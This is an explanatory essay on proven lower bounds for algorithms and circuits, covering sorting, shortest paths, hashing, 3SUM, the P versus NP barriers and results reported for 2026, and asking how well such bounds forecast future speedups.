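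Only the sorting bound was enough by itself to support a forecast, because it left almost no room for a faster algorithm. In the other rows, nobody could have told from the two numbers whether the algorithm or the bound would improve. The bounds for quantum search and convex minimisation correctly gave the size of a later speedup, up to a constant factor. The bound for finding a row of ones had left room for a 32-fold speedup that no algorithm could achieve.

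The limit also depends on which queries are permitted. If each query could test whether the marked item is in a chosen group, an ordinary computer would need about 20 queries to search a million items, halving the list each time. Grover showed in *Quantum computers can search arbitrarily large databases by a single query* that a quantum computer would need only one.

We can also learn little from the limit on quantum search about problems whose inputs an algorithm can inspect. A quantum computer that searches blindly through the 2ⁿ ways of setting *n* variables in a satisfiability problem needs about 2^(*n*/2) queries, or 1.41ⁿ. Ordinary computers have long been able to solve 3-SAT in fewer steps, about 1.31ⁿ, by using the conditions that the variables must satisfy. Bennett and colleagues wrote that their theorem rules out only a black-box approach, which tests candidate solutions without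 looking at how the problem is built.

In most computer science problems, as in satisfiability, the algorithm receives the whole input at the start and has nothing left to query after reading it. Counting queries therefore proves only that the algorithm needs at least the time it takes to read the input. Any stronger bound requires a proof about the computation itself.

### Lower bounds for 113 textbook problems

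Liu's survey shows how often researchers have proved lower bounds stronger than the reading bound. Liu, Thompson and others looked for lower bounds for each of the 113 families in Sherry and Thompson's census by following citations to and from the papers on the best algorithms. The survey records the year of each proof and notes whether the result covers only a special case or relies on an unproved assumption. It labels a bound "trivial" if it follows directly from the problem statement, as the reading bound does. About 65 of the roughly 110 entries in its table have only a trivial bound.

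Liu found matching upper and lower bounds for 50 families with polynomial running times. Of these, 32 were at *n*, where a trivial bound is usually enough, 12 were at *n* log *n*, and six were at *n*². The *n* log *n* group includes several geometric problems whose bounds Shamos and Hoey proved in 1975, such as finding the closest pair among *n* points. Another 22 families had exponential upper and lower bounds. These 72 families are the 64 per cent that Liu classed as optimal.

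Liu called more than three-quarters of the families optimal or very close to it, a figure that includes the 15 per cent whose gap grows more slowly than *n*. Calling those families very close to optimal is generous, because a gap of √*n* qualifies and would allow a thousandfold speedup on an input of a million items. Matrix multiplication was also in this group until OpenAI's theorem closed its gap in November 2026.

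The remaining 21 per cent, or about 24 families, have a gap at least proportional to *n*. Only four of the 113 families have bounds so far apart that an exponential speedup is still possible. Factoring whole numbers has such a gap because the best known algorithms for ordinary computers take more than polynomial time, while the only lower bound in Liu's table is the time needed to read the number.

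The 64 per cent also depends on conditional bounds, which include all the lower bounds in the survey from after the 2000s. Without these bounds, the share of optimal families could fall to about 49 per cent. Some of them relied on assumptions that were refuted in October 2026.

Later descriptions of the survey disagree about how many of its problems have optimal algorithms. Rome and colleagues repeat the 64 per cent figure, and *Algorithm Improvement*, the abstract of a keynote talk on the survey, says nearly two-thirds. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, say around half. Whatever the reason for the difference, "around half" is the safer figure for a forecaster, because it is close to the share that remains without the conditional bounds.

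The choice of problems probably also pushes the share up. Textbook problems get more attention, and textbook authors like problems with a satisfying solution, such as a proof that an algorithm is optimal. Nobody has measured this bias, but even a modest one would matter. If a solved problem were twice as likely as an unsolved one to get into a textbook, a share of 64 per cent in textbooks would correspond to about 47 per cent among all problems.

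Many researchers have already looked for faster algorithms for the open textbook problems, so the easy improvements are probably gone. A new search has a better chance of finding a speedup for an obscure problem with an equally wide gap between the best known algorithm and the proven limit, because that problem may not have had the same scrutiny.

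## Limits that hold for only one kind of algorithm

A forecaster who treats a lower bound as a cap on future speedups assumes that future algorithms will use only the operations in the bound's model of computation. That assumption was wrong for several well-known bounds. Faster algorithms exist that don't contradict the theorems because they use other operations, and some are older than the theorems.

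### Sorting numbers by their digits

Radix sort avoids the *n* log *n* limit on comparison sorting by using some of each number's binary digits (bits) as a memory address. To sort a million 60-bit numbers, it sets up about a million numbered boxes and puts each number in the box that matches its last 20 bits. It then collects the numbers in box order and repeats the process with the middle 20 bits and finally the first 20. Numbers that land in the same box keep their earlier order, so the list is sorted after three passes. This takes a few million steps, whereas any comparison sort needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case.

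In *Equivalence between Priority Queues and Sorting*, Thorup traces radix sort back to at least 1929, three decades before researchers began to focus on comparison methods. The comparison bound therefore never limited how fast short numbers could be sorted.

Radix sort slows down as the numbers get longer, because every 20 extra bits require another pass. For long numbers, the limit depends on which operations a program may use. Paul and Simon proved that the *n* log *n* limit still holds if a program can also add, subtract and multiply. When they allowed division and bitwise logic too, they found an algorithm that takes only about *n* steps. However, its intermediate numbers are *n*² times as long as the inputs, and no real machine could operate on numbers that long in a single step, as the count assumes.

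Fredman and Willard (1993), in *Surpassing the Information Theoretic Bound with Fusion Trees*, ruled out this trick by requiring every number to fit in a machine word, the fixed-length string of bits that a processor handles at once. Their algorithm still beat *n* log *n*, running in *n* log *n*/log log *n* time. It packs shortened versions of several numbers into one word, so that one subtraction compares a new number with all of them. They considered the algorithm to be of theoretical interest only, because its constant factors are so large. Andersson, Hagerup and colleagues (1995), in *Sorting in linear time?*, reduced the running time to *n* log log *n*.

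Nobody has proved that sorting such numbers takes more than the *n* steps needed to read them. According to *Beating Trivial Time for Tricky Triangle Tasks* (2026), researchers can sort them in *n* steps when words have about log *n* bits or more than about (log *n*)² log log *n* bits, but nobody knows whether this is possible for word sizes in between.

A similar limit applies to sorting data too large for a computer's memory, where the running time depends mainly on how many blocks of data move between disk and memory. In 1988 Aggarwal and Vitter proved a lower bound on these transfers for methods that sort by comparisons or move each record as a whole. They asked whether methods that work on the individual bits could use fewer transfers. *Lower Bounds for External Memory Integer Sorting via Network Coding* (2018) showed that they essentially could not, provided a conjecture about communication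 networks is true.

Two teams refuted the conjecture in 2026. *Undirected Multiple-Unicast Network Coding and Faster External-Memory Integer Sorting* (Li, Li and Liu, 2026) then presented a sorting algorithm that beats the 1988 bound. The algorithm mixes bits from different records, moves the mixtures and separates them afterwards. If memory holds only two blocks of *B* numbers each, the saving can be a factor of (log *B*)^0.000015, which is less than 0.01% for blocks of a million numbers. A variant raises the exponent to any value below ½, and the saving for blocks of that size would then be about fourfold, ignoring constant factors.

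### Shortest paths without sorting

Dijkstra's method, from 1959, finds the distance from one junction on a map to each of the others. It repeatedly takes the nearest junction that it hasn't dealt with and checks the roads leading out of it, so it ends up sorting the junctions by distance. With *n* junctions and *m* one-way roads, this takes *m* + *n* log *n* steps, and if there are few roads per junction, most of those steps go to sorting. The method only adds and compares road lengths, and researchers generally believed that no algorithm limited to those operations could avoid the time that sorting takes.

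No theorem supported this belief. Haeupler and colleagues proved in 2024 that Dijkstra's method is optimal if the algorithm has to output the junctions in order of distance, but the original problem asks only for the distances. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes about *m* (log *n*)^⅔ steps. It uses the same two operations as Dijkstra's method, so it stays within the model, but it doesn't output the junctions in that order.

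Dijkstra's method keeps a sorted "frontier" of junctions through which all the remaining shortest paths must pass. The frontier can include a large share of the map. The new algorithm shrinks it before doing any sorting:

1. It checks the roads out of every frontier junction, then the roads out of every junction whose estimated distance has just improved, and so on for *k* rounds, where *k* is about (log *n*)^⅓. None of this requires sorting.
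2. If the shortest path from the frontier to a junction is less than *k* roads long, that junction's distance is now final.
3. The remaining junctions are further away. Each frontier junction that still matters has at least *k* junctions whose shortest paths run through it, so at most one in *k* of the junctions under consideration can be of this kind.
4. The algorithm keeps only these frontier junctions, divides them roughly by distance and repeats the procedure on each part.

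For a million junctions, replacing log *n* with (log *n*)^⅔ reduces the step count by a factor of less than three, ignoring constants. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lowers the growth rate further, to about *m*√log *n* apart from a smaller factor. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Roditty and Kadria, 2026) reduces that smaller factor for maps with two-way roads. The only proven minimum for finding the distances is about *m* steps, the time it takes to look at every road.

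People already had reasons to doubt the sorting barrier. Duan and colleagues list several other graph problems where people had expected such a barrier and then got past it. The first case was in 1975, when Andrew Yao found a faster way to choose the cheapest set of roads that connects every junction.

### Hash tables and the first free slot

A hash table stores items in an array of slots. The program calculates a sequence of slots from each item, and a search tries them in order until it finds the item. In the classic design, called uniform probing, the sequence is random and each new item goes into the first free slot in its sequence. Searches get slower as the table fills up. If a fraction *δ* of the slots is empty, finding a typical item takes a number of tries proportional to log(1/*δ*), but finding the last item added takes about 1/*δ*. In a table that is 99.9 per cent full, a typical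 item takes about 7 tries to find and the last item added takes about 1,000.

In 1985 Yao proved that no "greedy" table can improve on the log(1/*δ*) growth of the average. In a greedy table, every item goes into the first free slot in its sequence and stays there. Yao also conjectured that greedy tables couldn't improve on 1/*δ* for the worst-placed item. *Optimal Bounds for Open Addressing Without Reordering* (Farach-Colton, Krapivin and Kuszmaul, 2025) describes a non-greedy table that improves on the log(1/*δ*) average, and a greedy table that refutes the conjecture.

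The first design, elastic hashing, isn't greedy. It divides the array into sections, each half the size of the one before. When a section is nearly full, a new item tries a limited number of slots there and, if they are all taken, moves to the next section, which still has plenty of room. In the item's search sequence, the slot it finds there usually comes before most of the slots it has just tried, so later searches for the item skip most of the failed attempts. The average search takes a constant number of tries however full the table is, and the worst-placed item takes about log(1/*δ*).

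The second design, funnel hashing, is greedy, so Yao's theorem still applies to its average. But its worst-placed item takes only about log²(1/*δ*) tries. Ignoring constants, that is 100 tries instead of 1,000 in a table that is 99.9 per cent full. Farach-Colton and colleagues also proved that neither design's worst-case growth rate can be improved for its type of table.

Guo, Pettie and Wan (2026), in *A Simple Analysis of Quadratic Probing and Other Open Addressing Schemes*, say these results show the "fragility" of Yao's bound to its assumptions. They list several rules a designer can drop, including the rule that items never move. Richard Brent dropped that rule in 1973, twelve years before Yao's proof, and achieved a constant average search time, but insertions were slow.

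Farach-Colton, Krapivin and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Incremental Open Addressing Has No Time-Space Tradeoff*, removed that slowdown too. If items may move, insertions and searches take constant expected time even in a completely full table. But if the table must keep growing while staying nearly full and keeping searches fast, a lower bound that grows like log log(1/*δ*) applies again.

### 3SUM and tests on three numbers

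The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The standard method sorts the numbers and then, for each number *c*, searches for two others that add up to −*c*. It starts with a marker at each end of the list. If the two marked numbers add up to less than −*c*, it moves the lower marker up, and if they add up to more, it moves the upper marker down. This takes about *n* moves for each *c*, or *n*² in total.

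In the late 1990s, Erickson's *Lower Bounds for Linear Satisfiability Problems* proved that *n*² is optimal for decision trees that test, at each step, whether a weighted sum of at most three inputs is positive, negative or zero. Many researchers went on to assume that *n*² was a limit for every algorithm, and derived limits for dozens of other problems from it. In 2014, Grønlund and Pettie's *Threesomes, Degenerates, and Love Triangles* called the evidence for that assumption "rather thin" and showed that tests on four numbers are much more powerful.

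Their algorithm uses an observation that Michael Fredman made in 1976: *a* + *b* is less than *c* + *d* exactly when *a* − *c* is less than *d* − *b*. It works as follows:

1. Sort the numbers and cut the list into groups of *g*.
2. Calculate the differences between numbers in the same group, about *ng* in all, and sort them. Comparing two differences is a test on four numbers.
3. Take any two groups and consider all the sums of a number from one and a number from the other. By Fredman's observation, the sorted differences already determine the order of these sums, so no more tests are needed.
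4. For each number *c*, move through pairs of groups in the way the standard method moves through pairs of numbers. Within each pair, look for −*c* among the sorted sums by repeated halving.

The last step visits about *n*/*g* pairs of groups for each *c* and makes about 2 log *g* tests per pair. The total number of tests is smallest when *g* is about √(*n* log *n*), which gives roughly *n*^1.5 √log *n*. For a million numbers, that is several billion tests instead of a trillion.

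The running time fell much less. The third step puts about *n*² sums in order, and writing them down takes time even though it requires no tests. With further techniques, Grønlund and Pettie got the running time below *n*², but only by a factor smaller than log *n*.

*Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (2017) later reduced the number of tests to about *n* log² *n*, using tests on six numbers. By then Erickson's theorem, though still correct, was no longer much evidence that 3SUM needed *n*² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponent of the running time itself to 1.9992, with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered.

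### All-pairs shortest paths and subtraction

A related problem is to find the distance between every pair of junctions on a map. The Floyd–Warshall method takes each junction in turn and checks, for every pair, whether a route through that junction is shorter than the best one so far. For *n* junctions, it takes *n*³ steps, and the only operations it performs on lengths are adding two of them and keeping the smaller of two.

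A proof from 1970 showed that programs consisting of a fixed list of such operations need *n*³ of them. In 1993 Karger, Koller and Phillips proved the same limit for algorithms that use road lengths only to compare the total lengths of two paths. *On the Difficulty of Some Shortest Path Problems* notes that most known algorithms, including Dijkstra's and Floyd's, work this way.

Neither model allows subtraction, which every computer can do. Suppose an algorithm must decide whether to go from *i* to *j* through *k* or through *l*. Going through *k* is shorter if

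*d*(*i*, *k*) + *d*(*k*, *j*) < *d*(*i*, *l*) + *d*(*l*, *j*),

where *d* is the length of each part of the route. Fredman's observation turns this into

*d*(*i*, *k*) − *d*(*i*, *l*) < *d*(*l*, *j*) − *d*(*k*, *j*).

Because the left side no longer depends on *j* and the right side no longer depends on *i*, an algorithm can sort these differences once and use the result for many pairs of junctions. In 1976 Fredman showed that about *n*^2.5 comparisons are enough.

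As with 3SUM, the other work still took almost *n*³ steps. Fifty years later, Alman and Vassilevska Williams reduced the exponent to 2.9995. Their algorithm removes the road lengths from the problem and then multiplies matrices of whole numbers, which neither of the older models allows.

### Testing a limit before relying on it

How well a lower bound works as a forecast depends on which operations it forbids and whether real machines have them. Ordinary computers can use digits as addresses, subtract, and put an item in any slot. Bounds that forbid these operations apply only to programs that don't use them. For all other programs, the proven minimum may be no more than the time needed to read the input. For 3SUM with a million numbers, this raises the largest speedup over the standard method that the proven bounds allow from a constant factor to about a million.

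Sometimes a program does have to work within the restriction. A general-purpose sorting routine may have to sort items of any type using only a comparison rule that the programmer supplies. It can't look at digits, so the *n* log *n* limit applies. The forecaster also has to check that the theorem covers the output they need, since the sorting barrier for shortest paths applied only to algorithms that list the junctions in order.

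An operation that a bound forbids may not help even a machine that has it. For example, multiplication doesn't speed up sorting in Paul and Simon's model. Better evidence comes from showing that a slightly larger set of operations breaks the bound, as Fredman did in 1976 and Grønlund and Pettie did in 2014. But these results were a poor guide to when the exponent of the running time would fall, which happened 50 years after Fredman's result and 12 years after Grønlund and Pettie's.

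A speedup does not always follow such a sign. The near-linear decision trees also work for 4SUM, which asks whether four of the numbers add up to zero, yet Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not improve on its standard *n*² algorithm. They also noted that nobody had found similar decision trees for satisfiability, and suggested that refuting the hypotheses about it might require other techniques. AI models refuted one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the same month, so a hypothesis can also be refuted without such a sign.

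## Why most problems have no proven limit

The limits in the last two sections apply to algorithms that may use only certain queries or operations. When a program may use any operation an ordinary computer can perform, researchers have rarely proved a limit higher than the time it takes to read the input. Most of the textbook problems in Liu's survey have no proven limit higher than that.

A proof of a higher limit has to rule out every possible algorithm, and it is easy to rule out only the ones that come to mind. An article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed to prove that satisfiability needs at least 2^(*δn*) steps for any constant *δ* below 1. That would mean that no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments, and it would also prove that P ≠ NP. Eric Allender and Ryan Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument makes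 an unwarranted assumption about all possible satisfiability algorithms. Thirteen months later, AI models found algorithms that need far fewer steps whenever the conditions have a fixed maximum length, so the claimed limit is false for those versions of the problem.

### Almost every function needs a huge circuit

Researchers usually look for general limits on Boolean circuits, because they imply limits on programs. A Turing machine that runs for *t* steps can be turned into a circuit of about *t* log *t* gates for each input size, so a problem that needs very many gates also needs very many steps.

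In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that most functions are hard to compute. A yes-or-no question about *n* bits is a function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. A circuit with *s* gates is described by each gate's type and the two places its inputs come from. Each gate has 16 possible types, and each input comes from one of at most *n* + *s* places, so there are at most (16(*n* + *s*)²)^*s* circuits of that size.

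There are 2^1,048,576 functions on 20 input bits but fewer than 2^1,013,000 circuits with 30,000 gates, so at most one function in 2^35,000 has a circuit that small. In general, almost every function on *n* bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ/*n* gates.

Shannon's counting argument doesn't identify any hard functions. Someone who fills in a table of outputs by tossing coins will almost certainly get a hard function, but has no way to prove it, and nobody needs to compute that function. The problems people care about are explicit, meaning that they have a short description. Explicit problems are such a small fraction of all functions that they could all be among the few easy ones, so Shannon's argument doesn't show that any of them is hard.

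### Linear bounds for explicit problems

For explicit problems, the main way to prove a limit on general circuits is gate elimination, as Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026) note in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*. Suppose we set one input of a circuit to 0. Any AND gate that receives this input now always outputs 0, so we can delete it and simplify the gates it feeds. If we can always find an input that lets us remove at least three gates and leaves a smaller version of the same problem, we can repeat the step for nearly all *n* inputs. The original circuit must therefore have had at least about 3*n* gates.

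Each input accounts for only a constant number of gates, so the total stays proportional to the number of inputs, *n*. Researchers proved lower bounds of 2*n* gates in 1974, 2.5*n* in 1977 and 3*n* in 1984. In April 2026, Carmosino and colleagues described a 2022 bound of 3.1*n* as the state of the art. For 20 inputs, that bound is 62 gates, but almost every function on 20 inputs needs more than 30,000.

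*A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (November 2026) proves a lower bound of about 2.4*n* for 3-SAT and cites a newer bound of about 4*n* for an explicit function. The best known algorithm for 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, so the 3-SAT bound leaves almost the entire gap open.

Stronger bounds have been hard to prove even for circuits with a strict limit on depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates between an input and the output. In September 2026, *Sumset Structure in Local Computation* still listed superlinear bounds, which grow faster than *n*, as an open problem for circuits whose depth is proportional to log *n*.

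### Problems built to be hard

Researchers can prove much higher limits for problems that they design for the purpose. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that more time lets programs solve more problems. The proof uses a method called diagonalisation:

1. Write a program D that takes the text of any program P as its input. Let *n* be the length of that text.
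2. D runs P on P's own text for up to *n*² steps.
3. If P answers yes in that time, D answers no. In all other cases, D answers yes.
4. Suppose a program Q gave the same answers as D and always finished within *n*² steps. When the input is Q's own text, D runs Q to the end and gives the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. So no such Q exists.

D takes somewhat more than *n*² steps, because running another program and counting its steps adds work, but it takes fewer than *n*³ on long inputs. The problem D solves can therefore be solved in *n*³ steps but not in *n*². The same argument shows that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time.

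D's answers are not useful in themselves, but a few natural problems are provably hard because D's problem translates into them. One is deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an *n*-by-*n* board, which takes exponential time.

Diagonalisation has not worked for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another seems to require trying impossibly many groups, but checking one group means looking at only 44,850 pairs. P ≠ NP is the claim that some problems of this kind have no polynomial-time algorithm. A direct proof by diagonalisation would need one such problem whose correct answers differ from the output of every polynomial-time program on at least one input. That includes programs that take *n*¹⁰⁰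 steps, even though checking a solution to the problem takes only some fixed power of *n*.

### Two barriers for diagonalisation

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay explained why diagonalisation alone can't settle whether P equals NP. They imagined giving every program an oracle, a device that answers one kind of question in a single step. The hierarchy proof still works, because D can pass questions from the program it simulates to the same oracle. A proof that works with any oracle is said to relativise.

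They then built two oracles. The first answers such hard questions that the ability to guess a solution adds nothing, so with its help P = NP. The second reveals only whether a given string is on a hidden list. A program that can guess finds a listed string at once, while an ordinary program has to try strings one by one, so with this oracle P ≠ NP. A proof that relativises would have to reach the same conclusion with both oracles, so no such proof can settle whether P = NP.

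The October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT led to a theorem whose proof must get past this barrier. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) considered a machine that runs for *t* steps and can make a guess at each step. Trying every sequence of guesses takes about 2^*t* steps. They showed that an ordinary program can determine whether any sequence succeeds in 2^(O(*t*/√log *t*)) steps. This is false with some oracles, including one whose answers are random, so their proof can't relativise. The proof uses what happens inside the machine by cutting the run into short blocks and translating each block into logical conditions. But the theorem gives a speedup rather than a limit, so it shows only that computation has structure that a black-box argument misses.

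Around 1990, researchers turned logic into arithmetic to find proofs that don't relativise. In these proofs, true becomes 1, false becomes 0, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The resulting polynomial agrees with the formula at 0 and 1, but it also has values at other numbers, such as *x* = 5, which help to check claims about the formula.

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that arithmetic proofs aren't enough either. They allowed some programs to consult a polynomial that extends the oracle's answers to other numbers. The proofs still work in this setting, but the answer to P versus NP again depends on the oracle. They called this barrier algebrisation.

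### Why a simple test for hardness would break encryption

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a different barrier in 1994, when they examined the circuit bounds that researchers had proved without diagonalisation. Nearly all of these proofs identify a property that the hard function has and no function with a small circuit can have. For example, fixing most of the inputs at random usually makes the output of a small circuit with only a few layers of gates constant or very simple. But the parity function, which is 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, still depends on every remaining input, so no such circuit computes it.

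Razborov and Rudich called a proof natural if its property meets two further conditions. A sizeable share of all functions must have the property, and a program must be able to test whether a function has it in time polynomial in the size of the function's table, which lists all 2ⁿ outputs.

Such a test would break pseudorandom functions, which are a basic tool of cryptography. A secret key selects one function from a large family. Anyone with the key can compute the function with a small circuit, but someone without it shouldn't be able to distinguish the outputs from coin tosses. The argument runs as follows:

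1. Suppose a natural proof shows that some function has no polynomial-size circuit. Its property gives a test that rejects every function with such a circuit and accepts a sizeable share of all functions.
2. Take a table of 2ⁿ outputs that comes either from coin tosses or from a pseudorandom function with an unknown key, and run the test on it.
3. If the table comes from a pseudorandom function, that function has a small circuit, so the test rejects it. If the table comes from coin tosses, the test often accepts it.
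4. The test therefore distinguishes the two, which breaks the pseudorandom function.
5. The attack is fast compared with guessing the key. With *n* = 20, the table has about a million entries. A test that takes the square of that number needs a trillion steps. If the key has *n*² = 400 bits, trying every key takes 2⁴⁰⁰.

If pseudorandom functions can withstand attacks of this speed, which is unproved, then no natural proof can show that an explicit function lacks polynomial-size circuits. If someone broke every candidate pseudorandom function, such proofs would again be possible, but much of cryptography would be insecure.

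Diagonalisation avoids the natural proofs barrier because it makes one function disagree with specific programs and needs no general test for hardness. But diagonalisation on its own relativises, so the relativisation barrier still blocks it. A proof that P ≠ NP must get past all three barriers.

### Turning a faster algorithm into a limit

In 2010 Ryan Williams combined diagonalisation with non-relativising facts about circuits. Surprisingly, his method uses a faster algorithm to prove a limit. If satisfiability for some type of circuit has an algorithm even modestly faster than trying every input, then some explicit problem has no small circuits of that type. Williams soon used this to prove a limit for a class of shallow circuits where other methods had failed.

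Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, describe a version that starts from the new 3-SAT algorithms. These algorithms can also count how many assignments satisfy a formula. The proof has these steps:

1. Diagonalisation gives a problem H that a machine with guesses can solve in 2ⁿ steps but not in 2^(*n*/2).
2. Each instance of H translates into a 3-SAT formula with roughly 2ⁿ conditions. The formula is very long but so regular that a circuit with a number of gates proportional to *n* can produce any condition from its position in the list.
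3. Let W be the problem of giving any chosen bit of the formula's first satisfying assignment. Suppose that W has small circuits.
4. A machine can then guess a small circuit for W without writing out the whole assignment. It connects three copies of this circuit, one for each variable in a condition, to the circuit from step 2. The combined circuit takes the position of a condition and reports whether the assignment violates that condition.
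5. The fast algorithm counts the violated conditions. If the count is zero, the formula has a solution and the answer to H is yes.
6. If all this takes fewer than 2^(*n*/2) steps, it contradicts step 1. W therefore has no small circuits.

The size of the resulting limit depends on how fast the algorithm counts. Every gate becomes a variable in the algorithm's input formula, so counting for a circuit with *s* gates takes about 2^(*Cs*/√log *s*) steps, where *C* is a constant. This is below 2^(*n*/2) only if *s* is less than a small multiple of *n*√log *n*, so the contradiction rules out only circuits up to about that size.

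The algorithm that removed many conditional limits also led to an unconditional one. OpenAI's paper on 3-SAT derived it for ordinary circuits, showing that W needs at least a constant times *m*√log *m* gates for infinitely many input lengths *m*. Wu and Wang proved a slightly lower limit for circuits in which an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.

The new limit is barely superlinear. For an input of a million bits, √log *m* is about 4.5, and the constant in front may be small. W is also nearly as artificial as the problems in the hierarchy theorem. The obvious way to solve it takes exponential time even with a device that instantly solves any problem in NP. A faster counting algorithm would give a higher limit, so future speedups for satisfiability may also lead to stronger lower bounds.

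### Stronger limits for exact arithmetic

Researchers have recently raised the proven limits much further for arithmetic circuits. These circuits can't inspect the bits of a number, so a proof has fewer possible tricks to rule out.

The best example is the permanent. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. For larger matrices, the permanent adds all the products that take one entry from each row and column, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. The determinant has polynomial-size circuits, but the best known circuits for the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix have about 2ⁿ gates.

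Aaronson notes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that the best lower bound for the permanent in August 2026 was of order *n*² log log *n*. That is barely more than the matrix's *n*² entries. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, and OpenAI released another later that day. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this result, written VP ≠ VNP, in the 1970s as an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, called it the field's most important result of the year so far.

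Anthropic's bound is 2^Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)). With the constant in the exponent set to 1, this equals *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3). For a matrix with 1,000 rows, that is about *n*^2.15, or 3 million, while the best known circuits have at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gates. The bound exceeds *n*³ only when the matrix has more than 134 million rows. It eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, but at realistic sizes it barely reduces the largest possible speedup.

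Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that both proofs compress a computation and then diagonalise. Aaronson expects the diagonalisation to explain how the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier, but couldn't yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of relativisation.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that on 24 November OpenAI proved matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform. Circuits in which each gate adds fixed multiples of two values need *N*(log *N*)^½ gates for *N* samples, apart from a smaller factor. For a million samples, that is about 4.5 million gates, compared with 20 million for the classic method, ignoring constants. Almost no further improvement in growth rate is possible for circuits of this kind.

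These theorems don't limit programs that work on bits, and neither does the new lower bound on matrix multiplication. Bill Gasarch points out in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), another post on Computational Complexity, that nobody has proved the bound for Boolean circuits.

### A superlinear limit for an everyday problem

OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper contains a bound on Boolean circuits for a different problem, element distinctness, which asks whether all the items in a list are different. The matrix proof shows that multiplying matrices too quickly would break a limit on this problem. OpenAI had not announced the bound separately. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Ryan Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it after publication.

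The news site Fakti.bg reports a theorem that a general Boolean circuit for element distinctness needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates for an input of size *n*, where *a* is some positive constant. OpenAI used the proof checker Lean to verify the exponent of matrix multiplication. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that extending the argument to Boolean circuits takes only a little more mathematics, and that Zamir is confident that it is correct.

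The Williams method had already given a superlinear limit for W in October, but W is probably far too hard for any computer to solve. Element distinctness is an easy problem that programs solve every day, so it is much harder to prove that it needs many gates. Infobae quotes Williams as calling such bounds essentially a black hole for research since the early 1970s, and the proof a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation.

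The theorem hardly lowers the cap on future speedups. A circuit can solve the problem by sorting the list and comparing neighbours, which takes about *n* log *n* gates, so even before the theorem, future speedups were limited to a factor of about log *n*, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. At that size, the new bound would be 35 per cent higher than a linear one if *a* were 0.1, and 4.5 times as high if *a* were ½. These figures leave out constant factors, which can easily be larger than the improvement in the bound.

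The bound also does not limit the running time of ordinary programs. Turning a program into a circuit can multiply the number of steps by log *n*, so a program with about *n* steps could become a circuit with *n* log *n* gates. The sorting circuit is no larger than that, so this conversion cannot turn any circuit bound for this problem into a proof that no linear-time program exists. Programs that use hash tables find duplicates in about *n* steps on average. A circuit has to build that kind of memory access out of many gates.

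To prove P ≠ NP through circuits, someone would have to show that a problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than every power of *n*. A factor of (log *n*)^*a* grows more slowly than any power of *n*, even *n*^0.001. The bound matters mainly because someone may be able to apply its method to harder problems. Zamir suggested that if the chance of ever settling P versus NP had been 1 per cent the day before, it might now be 5 per cent.

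Other experts disagree about how soon that could happen. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. A week later, on Computational Complexity, Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. The November results make it hard to say who is right. Nobody had asked OpenAI's model for a Boolean circuit bound, so a forecaster who looked only at the problems people were working on would not have predicted that result.

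### Problems with no fastest algorithm

Researchers who look for a matching lower bound assume that the problem has a best possible growth rate. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have none. For one such problem, given any algorithm that takes *t*(*n*) steps, there is another that takes at most log *t*(*n*) steps on all sufficiently large inputs. The same is true of the faster algorithm, so the possible improvements never end.

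This is possible only because every algorithm for the problem is extremely slow. If *t*(*n*) is at least 2 to the power of the next algorithm's running time, and that running time is at least 2 to the power of the one after it, and so on, then *t*(*n*) exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2ⁿ)), for large enough *n*. Each speedup may also start to help only at a larger input size than the one before, so only finitely many of them help on any single input.

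Blum built the problem by diagonalisation, and nobody has shown that a problem of practical interest behaves this way. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that enough research will bring the upper and lower bounds together. Blum later proved that no mechanical procedure can turn every algorithm for such a problem into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs, even though a faster one always exists.

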